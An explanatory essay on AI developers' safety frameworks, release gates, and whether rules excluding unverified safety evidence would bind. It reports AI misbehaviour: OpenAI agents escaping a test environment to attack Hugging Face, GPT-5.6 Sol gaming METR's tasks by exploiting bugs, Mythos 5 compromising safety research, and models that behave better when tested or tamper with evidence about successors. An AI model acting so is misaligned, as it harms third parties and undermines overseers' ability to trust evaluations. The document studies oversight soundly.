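# Written rules on safety evidence and how AI models are actually released

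## How AI developers decide to release a model, and the rules they have written

The release decision is the choice of whether to make an AI model available outside the team that built it. Large AI models get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of data, and the company that trains one does not know in advance everything it will be able to do, so it tests the model to find out. If the tests find a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, the company can release the model anyway, add safeguards first, or keep it back.

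Since 2023 a growing number of AI developers have published rules for deciding whether to release a model. These documents are generally called safety frameworks, and they include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most set thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous capability or behaviour at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back, and describe the tests that show whether a model has reached one. Developers write, interpret and amend their own rules, so only their practice can show whether the rules change what reaches the public.

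### From training to release

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since stopped relying on sandboxes alone and now monitors every internal use in which a model operates tools.

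Testers start with what the model can do in dangerous fields. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Testers try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a practice called elicitation, because a low score may only mean that the test was poor. For instance, they let the model reason step by step, or they take the best of many attempts. Some tests also involve people. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, mentions "uplift trials" in which Anthropic assessed how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices in biology.

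The company then compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with a model it called Astra. Drawing on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in several well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a high-level goal.

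No single test score is enough to determine whether a model fits a description like that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI's finding was a preliminary assessment, with a final determination to follow. OpenAI still acted on it immediately, pausing the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and committing to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment.

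Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research leaves even more to judgement. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would also meet it. Anthropic defines this as an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress that automation has plausibly caused in large part. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 81-fold.

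On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In a report dated the day before, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when that report covers a model that crosses the threshold.

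A dangerous capability does not by itself rule out release, so testers also examine the safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and limits on who may use which functions. Testers attack the safeguards as a hostile user would, which is called red-teaming, and some companies pay outsiders for every weakness they find. OpenAI documents both kinds of testing in capabilities reports and safeguards reports, which The Decoder describes as the basis for OpenAI's approval decisions.

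Once senior officials have approved the release, the developer publishes a system card (or model card, as some companies call it), which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. The developer may first offer the model to a few partners in a limited preview and only later make it generally available, so that anyone can sign up for it. The gap between the two can be long, and sometimes the developer makes a different model generally available instead. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic judged it too consequential to release without strong restrictions, and in June 2026 released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and it regularly grades AI companies in the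 index.

### Internal use, partner access and public release

A rule about "deployment" may apply when employees start to use a model, when selected partners get it, or when it goes on general sale. Months can pass between these points. OpenAI's two thresholds apply at different stages. In the text METR quotes, a model at the lower threshold, High, must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical threshold must have them during development, whatever the company's release plans. This explains why OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra before any customer had access.

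Anthropic's policy covers some internal models because a model that the company's own staff rely on heavily might have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and to tamper with the evidence about their safety. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (the pursuit of goals its makers did not intend) or from automated research than the models it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That period starts when the model is already in use. Anthropic also has a review before internal use, which is covered in a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026). The policy's section on scope has provisions for publicly deployed and internally deployed models, but none specifically for a model that only chosen partners can use.

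Critics find the rules on internal use weak. The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft bill, objected that the framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Zvi reprints Calvin's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The duties on internal models described above are in the policy itself, which Anthropic calls voluntary.

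### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on 19 September of that year. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic wrote that it had wanted such policies to become voluntary industry standards or to inform legislation. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December.

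Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that three large Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had not published one.

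All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for deployment, internal or external oversight, and a procedure for updating the document. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The harder commitments are less common. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. METR counted only whether each element was present, so these figures don't distinguish vague commitments from strict ones.

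Some laws now require developers to follow their own frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. According to GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### Who signs off, and under which version

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the ninth. Specialists at the company draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The report then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for deployment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* names Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as the officer in November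 2026.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the choice of outside reviewers, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it beforehand only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is in its second version, dated April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides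 oversight. In its November post, however, OpenAI wrote only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Executives make the final decision because they can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommended OpenAI remove.

It is harder to say who decides at the other three companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR's survey lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that all three companies had been publishing fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment independently of the executives. Meta has promised to stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and Meta cannot mitigate the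 risk, but it does not specify in that commitment who assesses the model.

Of the five companies described here, xAI got the lowest overall grade from the Institute, which found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Unlike the other four companies, xAI did not answer the Institute's survey, so it could have an internal procedure that the Institute never saw. But the published text is still weak, because it mentions only thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

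### Duties to test, duties to publish, and release gates

The promises in these documents differ in how much they restrict a release. Some only require testing. Magic, a developer of coding models, committed to "developing detailed dangerous capability evaluations" before deploying its most advanced models. A company could run such tests, get alarming results and release the model anyway without breaking this particular promise.

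Anthropic's policy includes a duty to publish: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." In these reports the company must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. It may redact the public version, but at least 200 employees receive the full text. Such a duty can embarrass a company or give its staff grounds to object, but it does not stop a release. Because the reports are tied to dates rather than releases, a model can be on sale before the next report appears. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

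A release gate is a rule that forbids release until a stated condition is met. OpenAI has one for models at the High threshold, which it will not deploy "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a gate that allowed release only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and assessed the model again. Version 3.4 lists a promise to delay among the commitments that depend on competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

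Only a gate makes a model's release depend on the safety evidence, and even then much depends on who reads that evidence. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to be stricter about what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI's own officials still make that judgement, and the clause does not specify whether they may rely on results that nobody else has checked.

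## Excluding unverified evidence instead of discounting it

If nobody outside the company has checked a test result, an official can discount it, giving it less weight than a checked result. A stricter rule would exclude it entirely.

An evidence-exclusion rule forbids whoever makes a specified decision to give any weight to a specified class of evidence, however persuasive it seems. People must be able to recognise the class without judging how persuasive the evidence is, so a rule can exclude "results that only their producer has checked" but not "weak results". If changing an unverified result from a pass to a fail could change the decision while everything else stays the same, the rule only discounts unverified results, however heavily, rather than excluding them.

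The philosopher Joseph Raz described the reasoning behind such rules in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). People weigh ordinary reasons for and against an action, but Raz argued that there are also "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, Ann hears late one evening about a complicated investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She refuses because she is too tired to trust her judgement. She doesn't claim that the investment is bad, and better terms would not change her mind, because her tiredness is a reason not to act on her opinion of the terms. Raz's theory concerns action, not belief, so an executive under an evidence-exclusion rule may find an unverified result convincing but must decide as if it did not exist.

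Lawyers make a similar distinction between admissibility, which is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight, which is how much the evidence proves. In a jury trial the judge rules on admissibility and the jury decides on weight, so jurors may never learn what the judge kept out. American judges use this power to screen expert testimony for reliability. At an AI company the same executives see all the evidence and make the decision, so to exclude a reassuring result they would have to ignore something they had already read.

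A bar on unverified safety evidence is closer to the hearsay rule than to the exclusionary rule, because the evidence counts once someone has checked it. Courts exclude much hearsay, a witness's report of what somebody else said, as unreliable, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. The exclusionary rule is meant to deter illegal searches. When a court applies it to drugs found in such a search, no laboratory test can make them admissible.

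### The argument for exclusion

The argument has three premises:

1. The producer of the evidence, usually the developer, gains from release.
2. The decision-maker cannot tell how far the developer selected the results it presents.
3. If unverified results cannot count, a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to pay for verification.

Excluding unverified evidence should bring better evidence to the decision than discounting it would. Unverified evidence can be skewed even when no one is dishonest, because a team will look for a bug in the test after an alarming result but may not bother after a reassuring one.

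An invented example shows how much hidden selection can matter. Before any testing, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 6 of those pass, while 72 of the 80 safe ones pass. A model that has passed therefore has a 6 in 78 chance of being dangerous, or about 7.7%.

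Now suppose that the developer may run three independent variants of the test and report any pass. A dangerous model fails all three with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so it produces at least one pass 65.7% of the time. A safe model does so 99.9% of the time. After a reported pass, the chance of danger is

(0.2 × 0.657) / (0.2 × 0.657 + 0.8 × 0.999) ≈ 14.1%.

A decision-maker who mistook this for a single test would estimate the danger at little more than half its true level. If every model with a passing result went on sale, about 13 dangerous models in 100 would reach the public instead of 6.

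Discounting is enough if the decision-maker knows how many tests the developer ran. The right figure is then 14.1%, and ignoring the report would mean acting on 20%, which is less accurate. A full record of the three results is more useful still:

| What the decision-maker knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting estimate | 20% |
| One test, one pass | 7.7% |
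| Three tests, at least one pass | 14.1% |
| Three tests, three passes | 0.9% |
| Three tests, two passes | 16.3% |
| Three tests, one pass | 80.3% |

If the number of runs is unknown, the figure could be anywhere from 7.7% to almost 20%, which it approaches as the developer tries more and more variants. Real variants of a test also tend to share blind spots. In that case the developer gains less from trying them all, and the figure stays closer to 7.7%. (If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the 70% catch rate is itself wrong.)

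A decision-maker could still guess, and one who thought one run and three runs equally likely would estimate about 11.2%. If the limit for release is 12%, the model is released, and the developer learns that it doesn't need verification. The developer also has a motive to run three variants, because this raises its chance of having a pass to report from 78% to 93%. Once every developer does this, the true figure is 14.1%, which is over the limit.

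A decision-maker who foresaw this could assume the worst about every unexplained pass. The estimate would then stay near 20%, as it does under exclusion, and developers would have a reason to get their evidence verified without any special rule. So the case for exclusion depends on whether decision-makers would stay that sceptical when the results look good and a launch date is approaching.

A regulator does not know what the developer left out. The company's own executives can find out how many tests their staff ran, so hidden selection is less of an obstacle for them. But they work for the organisation that gains from release, so, like Ann, they have a reason to distrust their own judgement.

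### Bentham's objection and the cost of delay

The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham argued against nearly all exclusion of evidence in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He thought a court that refuses to hear true information will decide more cases wrongly, and that it should question a doubtful witness and believe him less. He also opposed the rule that people could not testify if they stood to gain from the outcome, which English courts justified on the grounds that such witnesses might lie. An AI developer vouching for its own model is in a similar position to those witnesses. Parliament removed most of the rule in 1843 and 1851, and juries have since heard interested witnesses and discounted what they say.

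The example above quantifies the objection. If all developers honestly ran a single test and nobody could verify the results, excluding this evidence would hold back 72 safe models to stop 6 dangerous ones.

Supporters of exclusion can reply that courts can expose a false witness, above all through cross-examination, which Bentham relied on, but someone reading a system card cannot question the people who ran the tests. They can also reply that the exclusion lasts only until somebody checks the result.

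That last reply works only if someone is available to do the checking. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment and writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted the pages about external evaluations in leading developers' system cards. It found 2 of 122 pages in Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models, 5 of about 31 in OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, and half a page of 17 in Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Page counts are a crude measure, and these are more than a year old. Still, a strict rule at that time would have excluded most of the safety evidence from the developers that reported the most. It would have made no difference to DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), for which the institute found no reported tests of dangerous capabilities.

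Verification also takes time. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days. Waiting a month before each release would delay any benefit to users, and competitors might not wait. Anthropic cites competition to explain why it no longer promises to keep its own risks low regardless of what others do. If one developer paused alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

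Reviewers could shorten the delay by starting while the company's own tests are still running, and a law could impose the same wait on every company. A company that adopts the rule alone, when its model is already finished and ready for sale, still bears most of the cost of waiting.

### No release, or release by default

If a rule excludes the only evidence available, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the example, the chance of danger goes back to 20%. A company that releases models only when that chance is below 10% would hold this one back, while a company that holds models back only when it is above 50% would release it. Excluding reassuring evidence has no effect under the second policy, because the company didn't need any to release the model.

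In many safety-critical industries, the operator bears the burden of proof and meets it with a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers and holds that they should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer with no admissible evidence could not explain this, and so could not release its system.

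OpenAI publicly supported a burden of this kind on 30 November 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company proposed that leading developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. To pass the first, they would have to show that they can adequately monitor their systems' behaviour.

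The companies' existing rules are less uniform. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model's risk as acceptable if the company's assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed capability levels. The company must normally make that assessment before a new model's first external deployment, so release is not quite the default, but a negative finding from its own tests is enough for the risk to count as acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

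Anthropic introduced a similar burden in October 2024, requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. By February 2026 this case had become difficult to make for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling it out confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone. Under a stricter reading of the burden, Anthropic would have treated the model as over the threshold until it had firmer evidence.

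Unverified warnings need different treatment from unverified assurances. In the example, a failed test raises the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 64%. A rule that excluded every unverified result would leave the estimate at 20%. Managers can use a demand for proof to dismiss a warning, as they did before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

A developer has little reason to invent bad news about its own model. Courts admit certain hearsay statements that went against the speaker's interest for a similar reason. A sensible rule would therefore let unverified evidence delay a release but not support one. OpenAI did something similar when it restricted work on Astra after a few days of internal tests. Warnings from competitors are easier to doubt. Any warning should lead to a check rather than a permanent ban.

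OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has elements of both approaches. The company treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score does not rule out greater capability. But it also writes that a model can reach the warning score on an evaluation without having reached the threshold, and it looks for further evidence, such as expert red-teaming, to validate the finding.

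### What counts as verified

Evidence is verified if someone other than its producer has checked it, by a stated method and with enough access to find out if it is false. It can be hard to say whether a real test meets this definition. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

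GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the tasks did not allow. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

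On a literal reading, all three figures are verified. METR did not build the model, it stated its method, and OpenAI gave it access to the final version and its raw reasoning. The figures come from the same test runs and differ only in how METR scored the cheating. A rule could require testers to choose the scoring method beforehand, which in this case would have left 11.3 hours, the most reassuring of the three. Even when verification establishes what happened in the runs, people may disagree about what the results mean.

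METR's overall judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is harder to classify. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A rule that strictly excludes unverified evidence would have to specify whether an outside expert's opinion counts when it rests partly on the developer's own figures.

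METR may also not have been free to publish bad news. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said that, by informal understanding, the staff were checking for confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same conditions for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A developer with such a right could let only favourable reports appear, and readers would then be like the decision-maker who sees one pass and does not know how many tests there were. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI did this.

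Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public version of the model does not offer. The researchers found similar practices across the industry, and rated Anthropic above its competitors for how openly it compares models.

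A result that the public cannot reproduce may still be true, and outside auditors with confidential access could verify it. Until they did, a rule against unverified evidence would exclude it. The same card includes much less flattering evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers thought Anthropic reported this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The warning would have stood out more to a reader who ignored everything unverified.

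### Exclusion clauses in current frameworks

None of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's rules for assessing and accepting risk has a clause excluding unverified evidence. OpenAI comes closest to ruling one out, because it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including information about how robust the tests were. It therefore weighs all the evidence and excludes none. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their views but isn't required to. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it may rely on its own unverified results to decide that the risk is low enough.

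Google DeepMind requires a safety case for models that reach its critical capability levels and involves external experts "as needed". It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. When it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may take into account that other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

Anthropic's policy has the most detailed provisions on outside review, but they do not make the review a condition of release. External review is required for the redacted reports on models over the automated-research threshold, and for any other report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they comment on the company's reasoning and on any disagreements. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, so normally after the company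 has made its decision. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and "may require this later". The policy does not oblige the company to change its decision if the reviewers disagree with it.

The strictest language on evidence is in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers should apply "very high evidentiary standards" and consider that the systems may have manipulated key evidence. Even under these recommendations, developers would weigh unverified evidence carefully rather than exclude it, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. It suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, which would separate those who produce the evidence from those who judge it,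 as courts do.

Anthropic prefers arguments to fixed requirements because it found that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that lists of specific safeguards for future models were too rigid. This is a good objection to a rule that prescribes particular tests. It is a weaker objection to a rule that excludes unverified evidence, because such a rule can leave the choice of tests open and require only that somebody else check the results.

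The other published frameworks are unlikely to be stricter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study graded what the companies had promised, and several have since replaced the versions it graded. It did not search specifically for clauses that exclude unverified evidence.

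OpenAI could still add a rule excluding unverified evidence when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework. In November, it described how it manages risk, introducing safety cases and calling for stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. But a developer can write a safety case entirely from its own test results unless a rule requires someone else to check them first.

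## What it means for a rule to bind, and how compliance has been measured

Complying with a rule means doing what it requires, but a rule binds only if the decision would have been different without it. A company could obey a rule against unverified evidence for years without changing a single release, if outsiders had already checked the evidence on every model it wanted to sell. Economists use the word "bind" in much the same way. A spending limit of $2,000 a month does not bind someone who would spend $1,500 anyway.

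Compliance rates can therefore be misleading. Suppose a developer with a release gate finishes ten models. Nine meet the condition without any extra effort, and the developer releases the tenth even though it fails. Its compliance rate is 90%, but it would have released the same models without the gate. Suppose another developer also finishes ten models. Six pass easily, and it releases three of the others in breach of the rule and holds one back. Its compliance rate is only 70%, but its gate has kept a model off the market.

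### The counterfactual test

To find out whether a rule was binding, one would compare the company's decision with the one it would have made in the same situation without the rule. The rule could have been binding even if the company released the model, because without it the company might have launched the model earlier, sold it to more customers or left out a safeguard.

Outsiders rarely know what a company would have released without a rule. A company may postpone an announced launch and cite safety, but it could also be short of computing power or have an unfinished product, and safety is the more flattering explanation. Comparing companies with strict and lax rules doesn't isolate the rules' effect either, since companies that were already cautious may be the ones that write strict rules. Comparing one company before and after it adopts a rule is difficult because its models and competitors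 change at the same time.

The test is even harder to apply when engineers know about a release gate in advance. They may build in safeguards months ahead so that the model passes at the first attempt, and the gate then seems to have had no effect, although it changed the product. The comparison therefore has to start when the company adopts the rule, but by the time of release people may no longer remember which safeguards the engineers would have built anyway.

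OpenAI's restrictions on its own work with Astra in August 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a rule changed what a company did. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development at the Critical threshold, and the company tightened its safeguards. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face a month before, so it might have tightened them even without the framework. Minutes of the meetings or earlier launch plans could help show whether the framework made a difference, but they are internal documents.

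### Decoupling

A rule can be useful to a company even if it never binds. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations have the formal structures they do because society expects them. They called these expectations "myths". An organisation that builds them into its structure gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with its work. To protect that legitimacy, it relaxes internal coordination and control, and its formal structure becomes separated from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An AI developer's safety framework could reassure legislators and customers even if no executive consulted it before a launch.

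Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, revisited decoupling for a time when organisations face growing pressure to practise what their policies say, and distinguished two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. For example, six companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework failed to do so, according to Stelling and colleagues. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. All 16 companies that promised the White House they would join a forum for sharing safety information did so, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, could credit only seven with belonging to a forum that shared information on risks.

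Means-ends decoupling is most likely where outsiders have trouble seeing what organisations do, tracing results back to policies and measuring those results. All three difficulties apply to AI safety. Efforts to make companies follow their rules can make the decoupling worse, because rules that outsiders can easily check tend to be uniform and rigid. If a rule requires five particular tests, outsiders can verify that the company ran them, but a model with a danger that none of the tests covers can still pass.

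A rule can also bind without serving its purpose. A mandatory outside review might delay every launch by a month but leave the risk unchanged, because the reviewers lack the access they need to find problems.

A gap between rule and practice can arise without bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. In companies under identical pressures, practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without coordinating with each other, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A missing test report could likewise mean that executives wanted to hide something, or that two teams each thought the other was writing it.

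### Four forms of bypass

A company can defeat the purpose of a rule in several ways, some of which don't break it. The most obvious is **open breach**, which means releasing a model without doing what the rule requires. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI did this when it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

In **late compliance**, the company does what the rule requires, but only after the release. The evidence can still lead it to withdraw the model or add safeguards, but it can't affect the decision to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Under a rule that required outside tests before internal use, this would be late compliance.

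A **narrow reading** is an interpretation under which a rule doesn't apply to the model in question, or requires very little. The White House commitments of July 2023 allowed such a reading because they covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could release a dangerous model slightly weaker than the best on the market, and the commitments would not apply to it. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to compare new models with the company's own most advanced model instead.

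Finally, the company can change the rule before it applies, which is bypass by **amendment**. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but its final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities. Companies can also have good reasons to amend their rules, such as a newly discovered risk or a test that doesn't work. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell such changes from ones that weaken the commitments unless the company publishes a record of its changes and its reasons.

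An inspector who compares a company's conduct with the current text of its rules will notice an open breach, but will notice late compliance only if he checks the dates. He may find nothing wrong with a narrow reading of a rule or an amendment to it. A company could therefore have a perfect compliance record if it weakens each rule before it would break it.

### What the scores measure

Three sets of scores cover the largest AI developers. They are based on different evidence, and none compares what a company released with what it would have released without its rules.

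| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the scores | Public disclosures by 16 companies | Texts of 12 safety frameworks | Disclosures, policies and some conduct of nine companies |
| Items | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators without fixed weights |
| Lowest and highest score | 13.3% and 83.3% | 8% and 34% | F (0.33) and C+ (2.66) |
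| Median | 50.0% | 18% | D- (0.88) |

In a study published in August 2025, Wang and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the original wording, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Given the mix of yes and no answers, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The whole team discussed the remaining cases until it agreed on a score.

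The mean score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic 24 and Apple only 4. The study gives the average for model weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir has a score of zero in one count and full marks in the other. The discrepancy changes the overall mean by less than one percentage point.

A zero in this study means that the team did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and they may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Cohere and Stability AI got a point for external red-teaming but none for internal red-teaming. A company that invites outsiders to attack its model has probably also tested it internally, so the zeros are more likely to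 reflect a lack of public documentation than a lack of testing.

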